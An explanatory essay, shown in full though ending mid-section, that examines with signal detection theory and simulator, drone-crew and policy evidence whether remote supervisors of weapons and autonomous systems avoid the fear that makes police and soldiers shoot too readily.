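# Whether Remote Weapon Supervisors Escape the Fear That Distorts Shooting Decisions

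## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A remote weapon supervisor is a person, such as a member of an armed drone's crew, who oversees a weapon from a place that the people it targets cannot strike in that engagement. As software does more of the finding, tracking and choosing of targets, the supervisor's job shifts from aiming the weapon towards checking what a machine is about to do. Some people who favour remote supervision argue that soldiers and police officers sometimes kill the wrong person because they fear for their own lives, and that a supervisor who is in no danger should not make that mistake.

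The argument has three steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Self-threat, meaning the prospect of bodily harm to the person who makes the decision, makes people shoot too readily. The evidence comes from simulators, in which police officers shoot more people who pose no threat when return fire can hit them.
2. Remote supervisors face no self-threat. Studies of drone crews bear on this, since they show what distance spares a crew and what strains it adds. So do the cases in which an enemy can reach the supervisor after all.
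3. Remote supervisors should therefore not shoot too readily. The test here is the record of real strikes, above all those in which a distant crew was protecting "troops in contact", the military term for ground forces exchanging fire with an enemy.

The conclusion does not follow unless self-threat is the only, or nearly the only, thing that makes people shoot too readily. A supervisor who is completely safe is still under a duty and pressure to keep his own troops from harm, which is called force protection. If danger to those troops affects a supervisor much as personal danger affects a police officer, distance removes only one cause of the error.

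The words "too readily" are also a problem because they imply a standard for how much evidence a person should demand before firing, and the argument does not include one. Any such standard depends on how bad it is to kill a civilian and how bad it is to let an attacker go.

### Three ways to supervise a weapon

In the simplest arrangement, the supervisor fires the weapon. A pilot and a sensor operator control the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, from a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres away. They watch video from the aircraft, which launches a missile only when the pilot releases it.

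In another arrangement, the machine recommends each engagement and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The Patriot air defence system works this way in its semi-automatic mode. Its software tracks an incoming object, classifies it and recommends a launch, but the system doesn't fire until an operator approves.

The arrangement that matters most for what follows lets the supervisor veto, or stop, an engagement that the machine has chosen and would otherwise carry out. Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the battery launches by itself unless an operator intervenes. The hardware and crew are the same as in semi-automatic mode, but an operator who hesitates now lets the missile launch instead of holding fire. Patriot is an imperfect example because its crew works near the launchers, where an enemy may well be able to strike them, so they are not strictly remote supervisors.

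*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets US Department of Defense policy on these arrangements. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without a person approving each engagement. Unless such a weapon falls into one of a few exempt categories, three senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding.

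That text took effect on 25 January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to policy in December 2026.

The directive's definitions fit the three arrangements fairly well. A Reaper is a "remotely operated platform". A weapon that engages only the targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous". A weapon whose operator has a veto counts as autonomous because it can fire without further human input, and the directive calls this kind "operator-supervised". One of the exemptions from senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed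 attacks, but only against materiel targets such as incoming missiles. An operator-supervised weapon that selected people as targets would have to go through the review.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reads the directive as authorizing no offensive fully autonomous weapons at present. Tan adds that no report contradicts this reading, although the department has not directly denied deploying such weapons. The public record of remote crews is therefore mostly a record of people who fired the weapon or approved the shot. Applying it to people who hold a veto over attacks on human beings is an extrapolation that requires care, one reason being that hesitation has the opposite effect when a person holds a veto.

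The policy also does not settle how sure a supervisor has to be. Tan points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. "Appropriate care" is no more exact. Judging whether a supervisor demands too little evidence requires a way to measure how much he demands.

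### Evidence, errors and the criterion

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of choices between two possibilities on uncertain evidence. It began in the study of the senses, with questions such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) includes a short primer on the theory, which applies to weapons with little change.

The supervisor's decision can be pictured on a horizontal line that runs from "looks harmless" on the left to "looks hostile" on the right. Everyone the sensors pick up has a place on it. A man walking home with a shovel on his shoulder might fall somewhere in the middle, and a man aiming a rocket launcher far to the right. A bell curve on the left shows where civilians and friendly troops tend to fall, and another on the right shows where real and lawful targets tend to fall. The curves overlap because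 some farmers look like fighters, and some fighters try to pass as farmers. The supervisor sets a mark on the line. He fires or lets the machine fire if the evidence lies to the right of the mark, and otherwise holds fire or uses his veto.

Four outcomes are possible. If the weapon fires on a real target, the outcome is a hit. If the supervisor stops the weapon from firing on a civilian, the outcome is a correct rejection. Firing on a civilian or a friendly is a wrongful engagement, known in the theory as a false alarm. Stopping the weapon from firing on a real and lawful target is a wrongful veto, or a miss.

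The supervisor's mark is the criterion, which is how much evidence of hostility a person demands before firing or letting the machine fire. A low criterion sits far to the left, so a little evidence is enough. Sensitivity, written d′ ("dee-prime"), is how well the available evidence separates real targets from everyone else. In the picture, it is the distance between the peaks of the two humps, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). Sharper video or a longer look at the same man can increase that distance, but moving the criterion does not change it.

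Researchers cannot see the humps inside anyone's head, but they can work both quantities out from behaviour. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, set out the standard formulas, which assume that the two humps have the same width. Let H be the share of real targets that the person fires on and F the share of civilians that he fires on, and let z be the function that converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Then

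d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. A negative value means a low criterion, hence a readiness to fire.

Suppose a supervisor with a d′ of 2 judges 100 civilians and 100 attackers. If his criterion is at the midpoint between the two peaks, it is one standard deviation from each. About 16 percent of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation to a given side of its peak, so he makes about 16 errors of each kind. The table shows this case and four variations.

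| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Wrongful engagements per 100 civilians | Wrongful vetoes per 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 31 | 7 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 7 | 31 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 31 | 31 |

When the supervisor lowers his criterion by half a standard deviation, he lets 9 fewer attackers go but fires on 15 more civilians. When he raises it by the same amount, he fires on 9 fewer civilians but lets 15 more attackers go. Moving the criterion cannot reduce both errors at once, but better evidence can, and at a d′ of 3 both fall to 7. A supervisor could eliminate wrongful engagements by never letting the weapon fire, but the Department of Defense rules this out in its definition of failure, under which minimizing risk does not mean never engaging targets.

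A count of dead civilians is hard to interpret by itself, as the two rows with 31 wrongful engagements show. One supervisor has decent evidence and a low criterion, while the other has poor evidence and a neutral criterion. Only their wrongful vetoes distinguish them, with 7 for the first and 31 for the second. Skinner and Giesbrecht make the same point about research on lapses of attention, where experimenters long recorded how many signals people detected but paid little attention to false alarms. The experimenters could not tell whether tired observers saw less well or had become more reluctant to answer "yes". Investigators of real strikes, by contrast, may learn about a wrongful engagement in detail but will seldom hear of an attacker who got away because someone called off a strike.

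A single error is even harder to diagnose. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and the fire wounded two Rangers. He was twenty hours into the fight and in danger himself, so fear may have lowered his criterion. But all his sources agreed, and a calm leader with a high criterion might have given the same order on the same misleading evidence.

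### Fear and cost as reasons for a low criterion

Even with a full record of both errors, we can't tell whether someone fires more readily out of fear or by deliberate judgment, and the argument about remote supervisors depends on that difference. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2 and a criterion of −0.5. One is afraid and fires on evidence he would otherwise think too thin. The other is calm, but has concluded that an attacker who gets through will kill several soldiers, that this is worse than one wrongful engagement, and that she should accept more wrongful engagements to prevent it. Both fire on 31 of the 100 civilians and let 7 of the 100 attackers go.

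A low criterion can be reasonable. Locke and Robinson use the example of a doctor with an ambiguous test result. Missing a cancer can be deadly, while wrongly diagnosing one causes distress and expense, so the doctor reasonably leans towards the diagnosis. The best criterion can be calculated from the value of each outcome and how common each possibility is, and the same formula can be applied to the veto. Expectations matter for the same reason. If nearly everyone the machine selects is an attacker, a supervisor should need less further evidence to let it fire than if half of them are farmers.

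So it makes sense to look for a distortion by comparing a person's criterion with the best one for the situation, since comparing it with the midpoint can mislead. Locke and Robinson show this with data from an earlier experiment, in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. Some participants had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety or low mood and the others had none. The two groups were about equally sensitive (a d′ of 3.5 and 3.6). Given the rewards, the best criterion was about −0.4, a clear lean towards answering "high". The group without symptoms averaged −0.13 and the group with symptoms 0.05. The group with symptoms therefore looks almost unbiased when compared with the midpoint, even though its criterion was further from the best one than the other group's.

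The same data show the limits of the method. People without symptoms also missed the best criterion, as healthy people commonly do in such tasks, so a gap between the actual and the best criterion does not prove anxiety. The tones in the laboratory posed no threat, and the participants knew what each answer would earn them. A supervisor in war is given no table of rewards, and people disagree about the cost ratio, which is the cost of a wrongful veto divided by the cost of a wrongful engagement.

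A better way to isolate fear is to vary the danger to the decision-maker while keeping the consequences of each error the same, and see whether the criterion moves. This is hard to do cleanly because personal danger makes some errors worse. A police officer who fails to shoot an armed attacker may die, and he can reasonably count his own death as a bad outcome. When officers under threat lower their criterion, the shift may reflect both panic and a reasonable weighing of that risk.

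Distance should affect these causes differently. It removes the supervisor's fear for her own body, and she no longer has to weigh her own death among the consequences of an error. It does not reduce the harm done by a missed attacker who is about to fire on a platoon. If self-threat explains most of the low criterion seen in simulators, moving the decision-maker out of range should raise the criterion. But a supervisor who has calmly decided that missing an attacker is the worse error will keep a low criterion at any distance, even if she is wrong and civilians die as a result. Changing her criterion would require disputing how she weighs the two errors or rewriting the rules of engagement.

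## How danger to oneself changes shooting decisions in simulators

### The shoot-back experiment

A Dutch experiment comes close to varying only the danger to the decision-maker. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 police officers take the same video test twice, once with a cannon ready to fire plastic projectiles at them and once with the cannon off.

*The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter summary of the paper, describes the set-up. The officers had served for about 15 years on average, and all were fully licensed to carry a gun on duty. Each stood five metres from a screen that showed life-size suspects, holding a pistol that fired blanks and carried a laser. Suspects appeared suddenly from behind objects, and the correct response was to shoot those who drew a gun and fired but hold fire on those who showed empty hands and surrendered. Each officer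 completed 48 trials with the cannon on and 48 with it off, in an order balanced across officers.

The cannon used air pressure to fire 15-millimetre projectiles at the officers' legs. When it was on, it fired in trials with an armed suspect and hit each officer five to seven times over the session. When it was off, it stayed in the room, but the researchers told the officers it would not fire. Officers reported more anxiety and mental effort with the cannon on, and their hearts beat faster.

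Officers shot 11.81 percent of the suspects who surrendered when the cannon was off and 18.29 percent when it was on. These exact rates appear in a review by Li and Cui (2026), *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, which describes the rise as nearly a doubling, although it is 55 percent. With the cannon on, officers also shot armed suspects sooner, after 467 milliseconds instead of 493, and less accurately.

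Even when nothing could hit them, officers still shot about one surrendering suspect in eight. If the cannon added only the difference between the two rates, it accounts for roughly a third of officers' mistaken shots under fire, and the other two thirds would have happened even if the officers had been in no danger.

Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers so the researchers could check whether fear changed what they looked at. The cannon made no significant difference to how officers scanned the scene or how soon their eyes settled on a suspect. The only reliable change was that they looked at armed suspects for slightly less time before correctly shooting them (372 milliseconds instead of 394), which fits with their quicker shots.

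*The Anxiety Bias* reports that mistaken shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct ones. Li and Cui give averages of roughly 380 and 461 milliseconds, a gap of about 80. In *Anxiety and perceptual-motor performance*, two of the experimenters, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2012), describe the mistaken shots as almost 20 percent faster. From this timing and the eye-tracking results, the team concluded that anxious officers were acting on what they expected to see before they had taken in whether the suspect held a gun. Many of the officers likewise said that, with the cannon on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot.

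I find nothing in the timing that ties early firing to fear alone, however.

The gap was about as large with the cannon off. In any timed task, people who respond before they have seen enough tend to make mistakes, and the cannon seems to have made officers respond too early more often.

The eye-tracking result may also be specific to this test, since suspects who jump out from behind objects leave little time to choose where to look. In an earlier experiment that Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans describe, officers exchanged fire with an opponent who shot coloured soap cartridges. In that experiment, fear did draw the officers' eyes to the opponent's head and gun, and away from the targets they had to hit.

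### How far the criterion moved

Rounded to 12 and 18 percent, the two false-alarm rates lie this far apart in standard deviations:

z(0.18) − z(0.12) = −0.915 − (−1.175) = 0.26

The unrounded rates give 0.28. If the evidence, and so d′, stayed the same, the cannon lowered the officers' criterion by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A supervisor with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion who shifted by 0.26 would fire on 23 of 100 civilians instead of 16, and let 10 of 100 attackers go instead of 16. Whether that is a large shift depends on how far the relative harm of the two errors would move the criterion on its own.

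The assumption that d′ stayed constant needs checking. If only the criterion moved, officers must also have shot a larger share of the armed suspects. If that share did not change, d′ fell by 0.26 and the criterion c fell by 0.13.

The results for armed suspects do not settle which of these happened. Li and Cui report that accuracy fell from 83.71 to 78.14 percent, but this measures how well officers aimed, and testing the theory requires knowing how often they decided to fire. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, officers largely kept up their responses to armed suspects, which fits either account. Suppose they fired on 95 percent of armed suspects with the cannon off. A pure shift of 0.26 would raise this to 97 percent, which is easy to miss.

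The experimenters' explanation, that officers fire before they have taken in what is in a suspect's hand, counts against a constant d′. An officer who does this uses less of the available evidence, which should lower his sensitivity. The figure of 0.26 was derived from the mistaken shots by assuming that d′ stayed constant, so the real shift in the criterion may have been smaller.

A more recent experiment shows how much the assumption can matter. In *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, Koppold, Ehlers and colleagues (2026) recruited 235 adults for a task in which a figure on a screen drew either a gun or a phone. Participants had to press a button to shoot if they saw a gun and do nothing if they saw a phone. Errors could bring a painful electric shock to the hand with one figure, but never with another. The paper gives both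 rates that the formulas require, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Figure on screen | Armed figures shot | Unarmed figures shot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock possible | 88.4% | 2.9% | 3.1 | 0.35 |
| Shock possible | 85.3% | 15.6% | 2.1 | −0.02 |

These values are rough because they come from group averages, but the pattern is clear. The threat of a shock lowered the criterion by about 0.37 and made people much worse at telling guns from phones. Estimating the shift from the mistaken shots alone, assuming a constant d′, would have given 0.89, more than twice as large.

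Threat does not always reduce sensitivity. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019) gave a similar task to 54 police recruits and 22 civilians. Under threat of shock, the recruits shot more armed and unarmed opponents, which is consistent with a lower criterion for shooting. The civilians also shot more armed opponents, but the researchers detected no change in how often they shot unarmed ones, perhaps because the group was small.

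The shock experiments also help with the problem that danger can change the consequences of an error. The cannon fired when a suspect was armed, so officers were not hurt for shooting a man who surrendered, and leaning towards shooting may have felt safer. In the shock experiments, shooting someone with a phone could also bring a shock. The recruits and Koppold's participants still shot people with phones more often under threat, which is hard to explain as a sensible way to avoid pain. Part of the explanation may be that responding slowly to a gun also brought a shock, so they still had a reason to hurry.

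### How firm the evidence is

Li and Cui searched four databases up to January 2026 and found 15 eye-tracking studies of police decisions to use force, eight of which examined stress. They describe an increase in mistaken shots under stress as a consistent finding. The direct evidence from the cannon is narrower, coming from two experiments by the same Dutch team.

The second of these, which the team published in 2015, strengthens the first. Among 57 officers, the share of mistaken shots rose from 9.74 percent under low threat to 16.51 percent under high threat, a shift of 0.32 if d′ was constant. Some of the officers then practised for three weeks, with certain groups under threat themselves as they did so. None of the trained groups reduced their mistaken shots under threat significantly more than the untrained group did. Such practice can improve officers' aim under pressure, so Li and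 Cui suggest treating aiming and deciding as separate skills.

It is less clear whether experience protects people. Li and Cui cite work by Landman and colleagues in which ordinary officers became more anxious under return fire while members of arrest teams barely did, and the arrest teams shot as accurately as before. That result again concerns aim rather than the decision to shoot. In *A Reasonable Officer*, a study of 122 officers in a realistic scenario, 34 made at least one lethal-force error, most often by shooting a bystander who had quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it. Fourteen shot a man with a knife who was threatening only himself. Officers with stronger stress reactions were more likely to shoot him, but so were officers with more training and longer service. The study did not vary the danger, so it cannot show that fear caused the errors.

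The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because error rates depend heavily on the test. Among the studies in the review, Vickers and Lewinski found that rookies shot 61.5 percent of the time when the person was holding only a phone, while Olma and colleagues found no mistaken shots among experienced officers or trainees. The 12 and 18 percent measured with the cannon should not be applied to a battlefield, or even to another simulator.

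Li and Cui judged most of the studies to be of moderate quality and did not combine the results into a single estimate. All 15 studies come from Europe and North America. The plastic pellets in the cannon experiment cause only modest anxiety compared with a gunfight, and the officers who took part were less anxious by temperament than the general population. Real danger might move the criterion further than the pellets did, but testing this would be unethical.

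### Firing, saying and pressing a button

A remote supervisor with a veto never pulls a trigger, so it matters whether danger changes people's judgment or only what they do with a weapon in their hands. *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (Nieuwenhuys, Cañal-Bruland and Oudejans, 2012) tested something close to this. A suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or a more threatening electrical one. In some trials the officers fired when they thought it was time to shoot, and in others they only said when they would.

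The electrical knife made officers shoot earlier when they actually fired. When they answered in words instead, it did not affect their timing, although it generally made them more anxious. It also did not change their estimates of the suspect's distance, which were too short with both knives. The researchers suggest that anxiety changed how threatening a given distance seemed to officers while they were acting, not how far away the suspect appeared.

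The suspect was approaching with a knife in every case, so an earlier shot was not necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that frightened and calm supervisors may give the same answer when an instructor asks at what point they would stop an engagement, and then behave differently at the controls. A useful test would have them operate the real control while the engagement unfolds.

A remote supervisor may not share the immunity of the officers who only spoke, because pressing the veto button changes what happens next. Using a button does not by itself prevent fear from distorting decisions, since participants in the shock experiments pressed one and still shot too readily under threat. However, those participants were in danger of being hurt, and a remote supervisor is not.

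These results are also hard to apply to a veto, because in all the shoot-or-hold-fire tests people shot by acting and spared someone by doing nothing. The tests therefore cannot distinguish a bias towards shooting from a bias towards acting. A supervisor with a veto would have to act to prevent a shot, so the two biases would have opposite effects.

A frightened supervisor should veto too readily and stop attacks on real targets if fear mainly makes her quicker to act, but she should let the machine fire on civilians if fear mainly makes people look hostile to her. The knife study lends some support to the first possibility, because the threat had an effect only when officers acted. The expectation-driven shots in the cannon experiment fit the second. An experiment could distinguish between the two by giving half the participants a button that fires the weapon and the other half a button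 that stops it from firing, with the same suspects and the same threat of pain.

### What the cannon mixes together

Switching on the cannon changed at least four things at once: the officers expected pain, expected an attack, hurried, and were physically readier to act. The experiment measured only the combined effect, so it cannot show how much of the 0.26 would disappear if the officer were out of range.

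Distance most clearly removes the expectation of pain, which also triggers reflexes that interfere with seeing. In *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), a pilot study with seven officers, participants acted faster and shot less accurately when an opponent could shoot back. They also blinked about three times as often, according to Li and Cui, and were more likely to turn their backs on the opponent while reloading. A remote supervisor has no projectile to flinch from, although drone crews have other stresses.

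Haste is partly a reasonable response to facing a gun. In Blair, Pollock and colleagues' *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, officers aimed at a suspect who held a gun pointed at the ground and then either surrendered or tried to shoot. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Heusler and Sutter, 2022) reports that in this kind of encounter, the suspect needed an average of about 360 milliseconds to raise the gun and fire, while an officer who was already aiming needed about 380 to respond. An officer who waits to be sure may therefore be shot first. A remote supervisor does not face that risk, but she may have to hurry for other reasons, such as an imminent attack on someone else or a machine that will fire in a few seconds unless she stops it.

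The readiness to act is physical. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans cite evidence that anxiety makes the nerve pathway from the brain to the muscles more excitable, so people tense their muscles more and use more force. A supervisor who feels no anxiety should not react this way, but one who is anxious for a reason other than her own safety might. The error this would cause depends on whether her button fires the weapon or stops it.

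Of the things that distort shooting decisions, the expectation of attack is the most likely to affect remote supervisors too. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans describe experiments in which people heard a word that could be either "die" or "dye", and anxious listeners more often reported "die". Anxiety can create such expectations, but so can a briefing that describes a village as hostile, a radio intercept like those that preceded Ramos's order to fire, or a machine that has already marked a man as a target. A supervisor who is in no danger can therefore still expect the next person on her screen to be an attacker.

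## What distance removes and what it adds

### The case for distance

Ronald Arkin makes a well-known argument for taking self-preservation out of decisions to fire in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at. A soldier who can't tell whether the man in a doorway is holding a rifle may die while he finds out, so he has a motive to fire early. A robot can wait, because the army loses only a machine if the man turns out to be an attacker.

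Arkin repeated the argument in the UN disarmament office's collection of papers on autonomous weapons (UNODA, 2017), where he estimated that machines with reliable ethical restraint were probably a decade or two from the battlefield.

*Moral Predators* (2010), by Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, starts from what commanders owe their own troops. It rests on a principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, a commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. So if a drone can do a justified job as well as a crewed aircraft, commanders have a duty to use the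 drone.

This principle does not imply that a safe pilot makes fewer mistakes. Strawser applies the duty to use drones only if the protection does not "interfere with the agent's ability to act justly", so the duty would weaken or lapse if distance made pilots more likely to kill civilians. First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* quotes a 2012 article in which Strawser sets the same condition, calling drones preferable if they are more discriminate than weapons that put their operators at greater risk.

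Strawser answers critics who worry that flying a drone feels like playing a video game. According to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser’s "Moral Predators"* (2024), he replies that a pilot in no personal danger is less tempted to break the rules of war and can evaluate a target before firing. He adds that the military can record everything a drone does, so officers and lawyers could oversee every lethal decision.

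### From a fearless machine to a safe person

Arkin's argument is about a machine with no instinct for self-preservation. Using it to defend remote supervision means applying it to a person who has that instinct but is out of danger. Part of the argument still applies well. A drone pilot whose aircraft comes under fire can keep looking, because the worst that can happen is the loss of the aircraft.

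The other advantages Arkin lists for robots apply less easily to remote supervisors. He treats anger and frustration as separate problems from self-protection, along with "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into a story they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Designers can build a robot without these failings, but moving a person out of range does not remove them.

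Arkin's own evidence suggests that they matter. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat noncombatants. Violations were also more common among those who had lost a team member. His list of possible explanations for war crimes includes revenge, poor training, unclear orders and frustration, but not fear for one's own life. Fear may matter much more for honest mistakes, which have different causes from crimes.

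The argument also assumes that a person who is free to wait will wait. Arkin's laboratory designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack if it would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, or if no commander has ordered it. Engineers decide how certain such a machine must be before it fires. How certain a human supervisor must be depends on her training, her orders, her colleagues and what she has heard about the village on her screen. Her safety removes one reason to fire when she is less certain, but it doesn't determine how much certainty she requires.

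Arkin's robot risks only itself by waiting, whereas a supervisor who waits may risk the lives of troops on the ground. If she holds a veto, the weapon can fire while she waits, so she cannot be cautious simply by waiting, as the robot can.

### Less fear and a better look

In his reply to critics, Strawser describes two benefits of distance. A pilot who isn't afraid should demand more evidence before firing (a change in criterion), and having longer to look should give the pilot better evidence (a gain in sensitivity). Both should save civilians, but they have very different effects on attackers.

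For a frightened soldier with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of −0.5, the table shows what happens if distance removes the fear, improves the view, or does both. The values are illustrative.

| Effect of distance | d′ | c | Wrongful engagements per 100 civilians | Missed attackers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −0.5 | 31 | 7 |
| Less fear | 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Better look | 3 | −0.5 | 16 | 2 |
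| Both | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Removing the fear and improving the view each cut wrongful engagements from 31 to 16. So if remote crews killed fewer civilians than soldiers on the ground, that would not show that soldiers kill civilians out of fear.

A gain in sensitivity doesn't depend on the supervisor's safety, so an army could get some of it by giving soldiers in the field better cameras. The gain also requires time to look. A supervisor who has ten seconds to veto an attack is just as safe as one who has watched the same house for a week, but she gains very little sensitivity.

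When a mission allows time, there is a fairly strong case that a drone gives its operators a better look at the target. Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back high-resolution video. During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, which killed about 500 civilians and no one on NATO's side, aircraft stayed high to avoid being hit. The military ethicist Martin Cook, whom Olsthoorn quotes, observed that bombing from lower altitudes would have been more precise but riskier for the crews. Danger to pilots can therefore harm civilians even if no pilot panics, because commanders respond by keeping aircraft too far away to see well. Drones largely remove this trade-off between crew safety and precision.

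Olsthoorn is more tentative about emotions. He writes that remote pilots "might be" less affected by frustration, peer pressure or the wish for revenge, and he offers no measurements.

Distance can also make the evidence worse. For *Not so remote drone warfare*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) interviewed French Reaper crews, who then flew from a base in Niger rather than from France. One officer said that talking to local people about family life and cooking helped crews recognize what was normal and what was suspicious on the video. The French pilot, sensor operator, intelligence officer and image analyst also shared one cockpit, whereas the American system spreads these jobs over three places, sometimes on different continents. The French officers believed that this separation causes errors because each person attends only to his own part of the work. They had reason to favor their own arrangement,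 but their examples concern what a crew knows, and a supervisor on another continent could well know less.

### What happens in the crew's bodies

If distance removed fear and put nothing in its place, remote crews should be calm. One small study measured whether they are.

Valenzano, Moscatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Profile in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers During 2 h Operating Mission*, studied six pilots and six sensor operators from the Italian Air Force, all experienced men, during a two-hour daytime MQ-9 flight. The men completed a standard anxiety questionnaire before and after the flight. An armband measured the electrical conductivity of their skin, which increases with sweating. The team also tested their saliva for amylase, an enzyme that rises when the nervous system prepares the body for effort.

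The average anxiety score rose from 27.3 before the flight to 31.7 afterwards. The questionnaire runs from 20 to 80, so the crews were a little more anxious but still near the bottom of the scale. Skin conductance was above its starting level from an hour into the flight. Amylase fell below its starting level early on and peaked 15 minutes after the flight ended.

The researchers suggest that the men were tense before take-off, relaxed once the aircraft was up and grew tense again around landing, but that fits poorly with a peak after the flight. If the researchers are right about take-off and landing, the men were reacting to the difficulty of handling an aircraft. The paper reports no weapon release, so it has no measurements of a crew deciding whether to kill someone.

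The paper also has problems. Its abstract reports a stronger stress response in pilots, but its discussion reports a stronger one in sensor operators. In a second analysis comparing the two jobs, the change in skin conductance over time was no longer significant. The paper also reports that anxiety rose with the bodily measures, with statistically significant correlations of 0.21 and 0.29, but with only 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual test. Nobody took the same measurements on a day without a flight, so some of the changes may be ones that happen over any morning.

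So the study is weak evidence for the modest claim that people can become aroused while flying an aircraft that cannot hurt them. Wayne Chappelle, who led aerospace psychology at the US Air Force's school of aerospace medicine, describes a much stronger response. In Live Science's *Drone Wars*, he says that drone crews have racing hearts and surges of adrenaline similar to those of people in real combat, even though "their own personal lives aren't at risk".

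A French squadron commander gave Jeangène Vilmer nearly the opposite account, saying that crews spend hours searching or waiting and "don't have the adrenaline". Both men may be right, since drone crews spend most of their time watching and very little of it shooting. A survey average or a two-hour routine flight will mostly capture the watching, and both are likely to miss the few minutes in which crews decide whether to shoot.

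A fast heartbeat accompanies fear, but also anger, excitement, hard concentration and the knowledge that one is about to kill a person, so Chappelle's account does not show that remote crews are afraid in the way the police officers in the cannon experiment were. Fear for oneself is distinguished by what the person is afraid of. The officers expected something to hit them, whereas a supervisor in Nevada does not. If she is anxious, it is about something else, which might push her decisions in another direction.

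Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, make a similar distinction in their review of post-traumatic stress. They attribute ordinary combat trauma mainly to direct threats to the soldier, who afterwards stays on guard against dangers around him. Drone operators, they say, suffer more from moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done something they believe was wrong, and their vigilance turns inward as guilt and brooding. This describes people weeks or months after a strike, so it isn't evidence of how they made decisions at the time.

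The review does mention one effect on decisions. Worry about harming civilians, together with pressure to decide quickly, can leave operators slow to decide or unable to decide at all. In a crew that fires the weapon itself, this anxiety should work like a higher criterion for firing, with fewer civilians killed and more attackers missed. When a supervisor can only veto the machine's shots, the same paralysis lets the machine fire, so her worry about killing a civilian could lead to one being killed.

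Tiredness may matter as much as any of this. In a survey that Chappelle co-authored in 2011, 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high work stress, and long hours and frequent shift changes were among the main causes. He told Live Science that better schedules and other changes had since cut the rate of serious distress among drone pilots from about 28 percent to 10 percent. Stress that eases when schedules improve probably has little to do with mortal danger. Tired people are also likely to miss details on a screen, which would lower d′ and increase both kinds of error.

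Neither Valenzano's team nor Chappelle's survey counted correct and mistaken decisions to fire, so a criterion can't be calculated from their results. Arousal could still lower the crews' criterion if it makes them physically more ready to act, as the cannon did with the police officers.

### Killing through a screen

People are usually reluctant to kill, and distance may weaken that reluctance. Arkin writes that technology which lets crews in Nevada bomb targets in Afghanistan and Iraq allows "numbed killing", in which the person who fires loses the sense of having killed a human being. He draws on the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who argued that killing becomes easier as physical distance grows. Arkin treats this as a reason to put restraints in the machine, but it is also a serious objection to having a distant human supervise it.

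The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested the idea in 2017 with ladybugs, which they chose because people like them. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment. The team told 317 students that they were testing a machine that killed insects by carrying them on a conveyor belt into a grinder. Each student received ten ladybugs in clear plastic capsules and had to kill at least two, but could kill all ten. The machine was a convincing fake, and no ladybugs died.

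Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room, watching and hearing it over a video link. The team told half the remote students that the machine was fairly near and the other half that it was on the far side of the country. Those in the room with the machine killed fewer ladybugs than those who worked by video. How far away the remote students believed the machine to be made no significant difference.

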